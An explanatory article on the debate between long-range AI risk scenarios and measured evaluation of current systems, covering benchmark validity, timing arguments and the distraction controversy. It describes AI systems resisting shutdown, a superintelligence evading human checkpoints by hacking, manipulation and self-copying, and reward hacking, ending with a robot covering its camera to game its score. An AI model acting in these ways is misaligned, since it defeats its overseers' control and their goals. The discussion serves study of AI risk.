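# Long-range AI scenarios and the evaluation of AI systems in use

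## Two ways of studying what AI might do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks that require intelligence in people, such as recognising speech, writing text or reading a medical scan. Researchers study its effects on society in two broad ways. Some measure existing systems, either in tests or where people rely on them. Others reason about systems that nobody has built yet, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would match people across most intellectual tasks.

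Critics of the long-range work claim that AGI is so far from existing systems that discussing it gives little practical guidance. They argue that attention should go to the systems in use, whose faults researchers can measure and engineers can repair.

Defenders of long-range scenarios reply that some risks take years to prepare for, and that once those risks appear in existing technology, there will be no time left to prepare. Nobody can measure these risks yet, so work on them has to begin with arguments and forecasts.

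*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, an essay on a University of Cambridge website, accepts points from both sides. It agrees that worries about human-level AI are so abstract that people struggle to base decisions on them today. It also notes that people widely recognised biased algorithms and threats to data privacy only after well-publicised mistakes, and that such problems get harder to fix as systems spread into more important work. The essay calls this an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can hardly predict a technology's effects before it matures and often cannot change them afterwards.

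### An argument and a measurement

A long-range scenario is an account of how AI systems more capable than today's might behave or affect the world, such as "A highly capable system would resist being switched off." People reach such accounts by argument, thought experiment or forecast. A practical evaluation measures an existing system and produces findings such as "This tool misses two cases in three at this hospital."

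The scenario's premises are that a system pursues some goal, can foresee that it will not reach the goal if someone switches it off, and picks whatever action serves the goal best. The conclusion is that a system that meets these premises will tend to keep itself running. This conclusion does not include a date, a frequency or a named product. A critic can refute the argument by finding a false premise or a gap in the reasoning, or by producing a highly capable system that lets people switch it off. Refuting it by example is slow, because a defender can answer that the system in each counterexample was not capable enough.

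*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is a polemic against the view that AI threatens human survival. It argues that readers should lower their estimate of a near-term catastrophe because sixty years have passed without recursive self-improvement (an AI system building ever better versions of itself) or strategic misalignment. This is evidence against predictions that such things would have happened by now, but much less so against claims about what systems more capable than any that existed in 2025 would do if they were built.

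The hospital statement is based on records of which patients had the disease and which of them the tool flagged. These records give the tool's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, which here is one third. If the hospital had 300 patients with the disease and the tool flagged 100, a standard 95 per cent interval would run from about 28 to 39 per cent. With 30 patients and 10 flags, it would run from roughly 16 to 50 per cent. A recount of the records or a larger study could overturn the result within months. The figure is precise, but it holds only for one version of one tool, with one set of patients and staff.

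Scenarios can also be useful even if they don't come true. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare them with the contingencies of defence planning. Planners prepare for a plausible and consequential attack without first agreeing how probable it is. Sarma and colleagues concede to critics that a forecast giving an event a 20 per cent chance is of little help in judging whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how the expected date of AGI would move under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. They also advise decision-makers to settle in advance which observable events should make them reassess their plans. For example, planners who assumed that AGI was far off should revisit that assumption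 once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own.

### What a test can support

Evaluators use several methods. The most common in AI research is the benchmark, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats as a task and a scoring rule that together represent some ability of interest. The benchmark GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of school word problems, and its scoring rule counts answers that exactly match the correct ones. A controlled trial compares people who have access to a system with people who do not. A field study observes a system and its operators in their ordinary setting. An incident investigation traces the causes of a harm or near miss.

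All of these need construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, show how a benchmark can lack it. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score, as Bean and colleagues point out, would not predict performance on larger numbers. Researchers can check for such faults by comparing tests, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two standard checks. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should match each other more closely than they match scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

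Many benchmarks are poorly validated. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 on benchmarks for large language models (the systems behind chatbots). Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only about half of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

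The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls the practical consequence the "evaluation gap". Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Someone who infers from a system's exam score that it will work well in a clinic is therefore also extrapolating, less far than a theorist of AGI but often without stating any premises.

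AGI has the same problem, but worse, because researchers do not agree on what they would be measuring. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. They also report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. More evidence may not settle such differences. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 dispute over "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model, in which the parties largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

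Some people think AGI has already been reached. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that certain commercial models have reached a kind of AGI, since Anthropic's own model writes code about as well as its top engineers. Whether AGI is remote, as the critics assume, therefore depends on the definition, and anyone who relies on that premise has to say which definition they mean.

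### How the two communities formed

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) traces the quarrel to the first decades of the field, when researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level before long. Good warned in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. The early predictions failed, and the field entered a slump known as the AI winter. Most researchers turned to narrow AI, meaning systems for a single domain, and many came to see talk of human-level machines as a threat to their professional reputations.

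Two developments revived the old ambition in the 2010s. Deep learning, which trains layered networks on large amounts of data, produced rapid gains in applications from medical diagnosis to self-driving cars. And the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued soberly that machines far more capable than people could put humanity in grave danger. Celebrities took up the warning and funding followed, but so did a backlash. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars, and Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that it distracted people from discrimination by existing systems. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarized the critics' view that superintelligence was at best irrelevant to current problems and at worst a distraction from them.

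The criticism that long-range scenarios distract from present harms is separate from the criticism that they are irrelevant, and the two need different evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which people exposed to stories of AI ending humanity grew more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is evidence against the idea that discussing long-range risks makes individuals less concerned about present ones. It does not settle whether such discussion draws institutions' resources away from present harms, since a funder's budget is finite and a reader's concern may not be limited in the same way.

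Baum distinguishes "futurists", who want attention to go to AI that might one day transform the world, from "presentists", who want it to go to existing and near-term AI. Some futurists hope to build a general intelligence. Others argue that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there could be vastly more of them than there are people alive now, so even a small chance of a catastrophe that cut off the future would outweigh most present problems. Presentists follow the ordinary norms of science and engineering, by which long-term AI looks "speculative and untestable". Baum based these descriptions on reading and on dealings with both groups, not on a survey, and he acknowledges that some experts hold both views.

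A later study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, into "safety" and "ethics". It found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. These categories match Baum's only loosely, because safety research includes technical work on the robustness of present systems. The two groups are also less separate than they appear from that figure, since 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both lists.

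### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Writers on both sides commonly describe the split as one between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that these words run together four different things:

- capability: whether the concern is with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones;
- timing of impact: whether the effects on society come at once or much later;
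- certainty: how well researchers understand the issue, and how far they are speculating;
- extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or to put the largest first.

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and an issue can rank high on one and low on another. For example, neither "near-term" nor "long-term" fits an unfair algorithm in use today. It involves only current capabilities, but Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the inequality it contributes to could last for generations.

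The labels have also obscured what people disagree about. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at the time.

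AI's effect on employment is a near-term issue, but it is still uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. The systems involved are already on the market, yet economists disagree about how large the effect will become.

There is good evidence that AI is being used in cyberattacks, and the stakes are extreme. According to the same report, criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Such attacks can reach hospitals and critical infrastructure. It is not yet known whether attackers or defenders will gain more from the technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that much of the division between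 the communities comes from a tension between working on problems that are certain and working on problems that are extreme. That tension exists in many cases, but cyberattacks are a problem of both kinds.

The words also imply judgments about researchers. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) notes that "near-term" makes people who study discrimination sound short-sighted, although discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" can sound like self-praise, and the label may be inaccurate if loss of control over AI systems causes serious harm within a decade.

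Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that research on long-range scenarios and research on present harms are connected. Research directions, policies and collaborations set up now could shape what happens when far more capable systems arrive, so people who worry about the distant future have a reason to care about present regulation. Those who work on present harms could use the long-range researchers' forecasting and contingency planning.

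Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, add that the effects of present AI, such as those on surveillance or jobs, could leave a society more vulnerable to dangers from later systems. They also note that even with goodwill between the communities, researchers would still disagree about how much uncertainty to accept before acting and what counts as evidence. When a present-day system fails in a way that resembles a long-range scenario, some see a small-scale demonstration of the larger danger, while others see a fault in one system that nobody should extrapolate from.

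## When to start: overpopulation on Mars and the approaching asteroid

Someone who accepts that a long-range scenario could happen still has to decide when to start preparing for it. The best-known argument for waiting comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu.

Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reports a 2015 interview in which Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, people may have colonised Mars and pollution there may be killing them, and someone could ask how he can fail to care about those deaths. Ng answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said an evil AI might likewise appear in hundreds or thousands of years, but this was "so far away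 that I don't know how to productively work on that".

That last remark makes two claims, that the danger is remote and that nobody knows how to do useful work on it now. Ng treats the second as a result of the first, but either can be true without the other. Engineers already design storage for nuclear waste that will be dangerous for thousands of years, and a doctor may have no effective treatment for a patient who will die within weeks.

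Ng argued that the danger was remote. Translation systems had by then been trained on far more Chinese and English text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn very differently and that human-level AI would need new algorithms and ideas. But he gave no separate reason for thinking that useful work was impossible.

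Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he did not object to others forming committees to study killer robots, but did not want to sit on one. He expected AI to replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested that the government might pay displaced workers to study. So Ng was willing to prepare for a harm that had not yet happened if he thought it was close and could name a way to address it.

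His "hundreds of years" now looks long compared with other researchers' forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 32 years after his interview. That is only a forecast, but anyone who repeats the Mars comparison today has to explain why most of those researchers are wrong by centuries.

### Russell's asteroid

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He asks what people would do if they detected a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. They would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. He argues that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long people need to prepare as well as on when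 the problem will arrive.

Russell also calls the Mars analogy false. It is persuasive partly because it seems that nobody would try to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments already spend huge sums on making AI more capable. He proposes a different analogy, in which humanity plans to move to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe, drink or eat there.

This version assumes that present research leads towards human-level machines, which Ng denied. He saw no "realistic path" from the software of 2015 to software that could turn evil. If he was right, the money was going into other kinds of useful machines, and nobody was working towards human-level ones. Russell and Ng therefore disagree about where AI research is heading as well as about the merits of preparing early.

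The asteroid analogy is a good answer to the claim that a remote danger can wait, but a much weaker answer to the claim that nobody knows how to work on the danger. An asteroid has an orbit and a date of impact, and engineers know from physics that they have to change its course enough to make it miss. They could begin measuring and designing on the day of the discovery. In 2015 nobody could say how a human-level AI would work, so it was hard to say which safety technique would suit it.

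Another of Russell's examples comes closer to the case of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, retells it in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Astronomers spot a spaceship that will land in thirty years, and nobody knows what the aliens want or can do. Yudkowsky thinks people should still start considering their options that day. He thinks anyone who says that nothing can be done until the aliens are closer ought to have a schedule of what to do later and when, and he suspects that those without one are procrastinating.

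For AI, Yudkowsky recommends that a doubtful researcher spend two hours by the clock looking for approaches. He also points to research already under way, including a 2016 paper in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues tried to turn the worry into problems that engineers could study. Such research addresses Ng's complaint about productivity because a sceptic can read and judge it, though the sceptic may still doubt that it will be useful by the time AGI arrives.

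### What it costs to wait for a sign

Lead time is how long people need to prepare for a risk once they start. Suppose preparation takes ten years and a clear sign of the danger appears three years before it arrives. If the danger arrives in 2040, people who wait for the sign start in 2037 and are ready in 2047, seven years late. They would be just as late if the danger arrived in 2240.

In general, people who wait for the sign are late by the lead time minus the warning time:

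years late = lead time − warning time = 10 − 3 = 7

A policy of waiting for a sign falls short by the same seven years whenever the danger comes, so "it is centuries away" does not justify waiting.

The date matters to whether anyone should start today. Someone who knew that the danger would arrive in 2240 could do other things until 2230, but expert forecasts are too unstable to provide such a date. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers who gave even odds of full automation in either 44 or 121 years, depending on whether the question mentioned "tasks" or "occupations". With an uncertain date, the sensible time to start is when the chance that the danger will arrive within the next ten years becomes too large to accept. People will disagree about when that is, but they can at least express their disagreement in probabilities.

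Someone who favours waiting can also dispute the estimates of ten years' preparation and three years' warning. If the warning came twelve years ahead, waiting for it would do no harm and might save a decade of work on a danger that never came. Preparation could also take less time if it started later. Yudkowsky estimates that one computer science graduate can do in a week what the whole machine-learning field could barely do about five years earlier. He means this as a warning that AGI could arrive sooner than today's engineers feel it will, but better tools should speed up safety research as well. If work that would take ten years starting now took only four when started later, people who waited for a three-year warning would be one year late instead of seven. Better software would probably do less to speed up passing laws, negotiating treaties and training inspectors.

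### When early work pays

The timing argument assumes that early work is of some use when the danger arrives, which is what Ng doubted. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this:

value of early work = (share that stays useful × probability of the danger × loss avoided) − cost

Suppose, as an invented example, that the danger has a probability of 5 per cent, the work costs 10, and it would avoid a loss of 1,000 if all of it stayed useful. If a tenth of the work stays useful, its net value is 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 − 10, or −5. If half stays useful, the net value is +15. The work breaks even if one fifth stays useful.

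Ng's remark about productivity amounts to a claim that almost none of today's safety research will still be useful when it is needed. Two people can agree on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and still reach opposite conclusions about funding because one of them expects present research to be obsolete by the time it is needed. To resolve the disagreement, they would have to look at whether earlier safety research remained useful as the systems changed, because evidence about the danger would not settle it.

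However, a small trial project can help estimate the share before all the work is funded. Suppose the share is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and a trial costing 1 would reveal which. Funding all the work without a trial has an expected value of +5, the average of −5 and +15. Running the trial and continuing only if the share is 0.5 has an expected value of +6.5. Some exploratory work can therefore be a good investment even for people who doubt that most of it will last, as long as they are prepared to stop.

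Another way to reach a positive answer is to assume a very large loss. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said that they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests an upper limit of roughly 1 in 10 million, which is about the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

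If the loss in the invented example rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, work is worth +40 even if only a thousandth of it stays useful. Many people distrust such results, because if a big enough disaster can outweigh any improbability, anyone can justify any demand by naming one. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that the probabilities researchers have claimed for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That is a fair defence of taking the risk seriously, but it gives a funder little help in choosing what to do about it, because when the loss is enormous, every project with the slightest chance of helping looks worthwhile.

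### Stopping at a checkpoint

Some sceptics accept that dangerous machines are possible but expect people to have plenty of chances to stop them. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the shortest version. One can always imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer, he writes, and the way to deal with it is "don't build one". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning behind such remarks as an argument about checkpoints. Before a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, people would have to pass several points at which they could still intervene:

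- building the system at all;
- giving up control of the resources it needs;
- developing a fully automated economy;
- giving it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- leaving it switched on once it had become a threat.

The argument concludes that people can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well at these points. One of its sources, a 2023 article by Blake Richards and colleagues, compares a superintelligence's need for people, who would supply its energy and chips, with people's need for plants, which produce oxygen. Until machines could run the whole economy, such a system would have a reason to keep people alive. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk, though he had human misuse in mind.

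Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could rely on any checkpoint after a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, break into military networks and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to shut it down. Much of this follows from their definition, taken from Bostrom, of a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. A system that far exceeded people at hacking and persuasion would no doubt find ways around them. The argument is weaker for a system that programs better than people but is poor at deceiving its operators. If systems like that come first, people might catch their faults and learn from them.

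Swoboda and colleagues find the decision whether to build such a system more promising, but it depends on developers recognising a dangerous system in advance and agreeing not to build it. Large models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and developers understand little of how the models work internally. Experts are therefore likely to disagree about whether a system is dangerous, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger. They note that no leading company joined when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development.

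One refusal is weak evidence of what companies would do after a serious accident, but it does show that "don't build one" is advice to many competing organisations at once. Following that advice also takes advance preparation. Developers can refuse to build a dangerous system only if they have tests that identify one, and governments that want to restrain developers who don't refuse need laws and inspectors in place before the decision is made.

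Oren Etzioni, the AI researcher who answered Bostrom with survey evidence, has suggested watching for "canaries", developments that would warn of approaching human-level AI. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objects that this is safe only if ample time remains between these warnings and AGI. Etzioni's proposal is better than waiting for an unspecified sign, because people can ask how many years of warning each canary would give.

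### Whether anyone will recognise the sign

Yudkowsky thinks people who wait for a sign will never agree they have seen one. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time. When each sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 per cent reacted. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Yudkowsky thinks people try to appear calm because they do not want to look frightened, and then take each other's calm as evidence of safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people find it easier to act on because it makes leaving socially acceptable.

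In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that there will be no agreed signal to start preparing for AGI, because every sign will stay open to dispute. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. Sceptics can say the same of any later achievement. People in a field also can't reliably foresee its breakthroughs. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one.

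Yudkowsky chose these stories for their surprise, so they prove less than they seem to. He admits that plenty of technologies were decades away when experts said so. But he argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same to an expert two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two replied. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50 and 60 per cent, and within months a paper reported up to 70.

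The prediction still held at that point, but the silence matters to anyone who hopes to name warning signs in advance. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to settle beforehand which events would change their plans. This is a sensible answer to Yudkowsky, but it works only if experts will commit to such events. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the essay's bleak ending, in which people who wait will act too late "to help much, in the best case". Lawmakers face a similar "evidence dilemma" when they must choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting until harm may be hard to prevent.

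Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, accepts that embarrassment makes people slow to react but doubts that they need an alarm. She points out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment with an added alarm, the participant sitting with actors stayed in the room. She argues that societies usually come to take a danger seriously as evidence accumulates, discussion spreads and a few people risk looking foolish by speaking early, but admits that this process does not look obviously adequate for AI.

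Events since 2017 partly support both Grace and Yudkowsky. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, leading scientists warned publicly of human extinction and governments took up the subject, though there was no single event that everyone accepted as proof, which is close to what Grace describes. But experts continued to disagree about what the new systems showed, and the 2023 dispute over "sparks" of general intelligence went much as Yudkowsky expected. If concern grows gradually, the warning time in the earlier calculation has no clear start, and what matters is whether enough people are persuaded while there is still time to prepare.

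### Whether long-range talk crowds out present harms

The calculation of early work's value left out other uses of the money. If spending 10 on retraining displaced workers would bring a net benefit of 20, then safety research worth +15 is the worse choice for a funder who can afford only one. Many critics of extinction warnings similarly object that the warnings use up attention and effort that society owes to people whom AI is harming now.

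The complaint became common in 2023. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google that May and spoke about the dangers of AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems. Later that month, many AI scientists and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It argued that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

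Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial published that June, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine does harm by making nations compete to build it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial said such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues report that Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the industry, sees the talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. She also questions the credibility of those who switch from praising the technology to warning of its dangers.

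Swoboda and colleagues turn these criticisms into a formal argument. According to the argument, talk of extinction has four effects that distract society from present harms. They ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

On hype and investment, they agree that funding rose. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the money and the warnings, and that investors' money could pay for work on both present and future risks. On executives' influence over policy, they reply that business leaders have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. They accept that executives who push for self-regulation could distract governments from present harms, but attribute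 this to ordinary commercial interest.

Another part of the argument is that companies steer public discussion towards future risks. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this, and think it would be a dangerous strategy because a frightened public tends to want more regulation. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

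The reply shows that critics had not demonstrated the causes they alleged, and that governments did not stop addressing present harms. But it cannot rule out that governments would have done more about those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues allow that "some distraction" is possible, for instance when people must choose between safety measures that suit different risks. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause. His position does not make the reasoning wrong, just as the wealth of the people Gebru criticises does not make their warnings false.

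Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a more recent, academic version of this complaint. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold but poorly supported claims, with little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They argue that this speculation harms the regulation of existing AI. Their review is evidence about the quality of the papers, but to show that the papers harmed regulation, they would need to trace how the papers affected what regulators did.

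### What the survey experiments found

The best direct test of the distraction claim so far measured public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

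They assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, on either the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, and the fourth read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

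Headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

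One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which was well within chance. Its reported P value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is consistent with a small drop but not with one as large as in the second experiment.

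In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that long-term discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments are good evidence against one version of the claim, in which a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they did not test the effect of years of such coverage.

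Participants in all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaigning organisations, also report that public concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. If this is right, the warnings have probably not displaced present harms in the public's mind, though they may have strongly influenced the much smaller number of people who write laws and award grants.

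A survey participant can rate biased software at nine out of ten and extinction at seven without giving anything up, but an agency has to divide its staff. If it has ten inspectors and assigns three to advanced models, only seven are left to examine hiring software, even if all ten think bias is the more serious problem. But alarm about extinction might also persuade a government to pay for five more inspectors, some of whom could work on bias. To find out which happens more often, researchers would need records of budgets, grants and staff time from before and after institutions took up long-range risks, and the same records from similar institutions that did not. Swoboda and colleagues come closest to providing this evidence by citing continued funding for AI ethics organisations, but funding that held steady might otherwise have grown.

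## Reward hacking: from a thought experiment to a measured fault

Ng doubted that anyone in 2015 could do productive work on the dangers of advanced AI. Ten years of experiments have since tested one idea from that period, "wireheading", and show how much of it lasted. The word comes from science fiction, in which people run a wire into the pleasure centres of their own brains and lose interest in everything else.

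Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it try out actions and giving it a number, the reward, for how well it did. Training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. The designer hopes the system will earn its reward by doing the task, but a capable enough system could instead tamper with the sensor or chip that computes the reward, which in AI is called wireheading.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treated wireheading as an extreme case of reward hacking, a more ordinary fault in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. A system with a loophole in its objective can do this without access to its own circuits, and researchers could already build such systems and watch what they did.

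### Five problems for experiment

Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time was about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues left such scenarios out because they thought nobody needed them to discuss accidents, and that they could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and described five problems that researchers could study with the systems they had:

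- Avoiding side effects: how to stop a robot from knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Avoiding reward hacking: how to stop a system from gaming its objective.
- Scalable oversight: how to train a system on a goal that people can only occasionally check in detail.
- Safe exploration: how to let a robot experiment with mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
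- Robustness to distributional shift: how to make a system behave sensibly in settings unlike those it was trained in.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses the "futurist community", including MIRI. It says MIRI had already studied wireheading, but in a philosophical way and with little attention to modern machine learning. It describes experiments on existing systems as likely to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

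In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would be important for future systems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) acknowledged that many machine-learning researchers wondered how much safety research was possible yet. The paper by Amodei and colleagues answered that doubt by proposing experiments. For reward hacking, it suggested simulated worlds in which a learning agent could distort its own perceptions, so that researchers could see whether the agent pursued the real goal or only the appearance of success. Raji and Dobbe later criticised the paper for paying too little attention to the people and institutions around a system.

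Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has general causes, because they expected some readers to see each case as one designer's mistake, fixable with a better objective. A system often observes only part of the world it is supposed to change. Complicated software contains bugs that a system can exploit. A measure that normally goes with success can stop doing so once a system is trained to maximise it, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a robot rewarded for using up bleach, because bleach use normally goes with clean floors, might pour it down the drain.

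If the causes are general, reward hacking should appear in systems from different developers and in many kinds of task. Amodei and colleagues also expected it to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

### The cleaning robot

The main example is an imaginary robot that tidies an office. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10 messes and the robot loses 1 point for each one its camera can see. It also loses 0.5 points for the effort of cleaning up each mess, or 0.5 points in total for covering the camera.

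| What the robot does | Penalty for visible messes | Cost of effort | Score | Messes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Cleans everything | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Covers the camera | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 10 |

An office-cleaning robot scored on how little mess a camera shows can get the best score by covering the camera, leaving the office as dirty as before. The designer wanted a clean office but wrote an objective about visible mess. The robot does not need to be very intelligent or to want to deceive anyone. If it happens to cover the camera a few times during training, the higher score makes it more likely to do so again.

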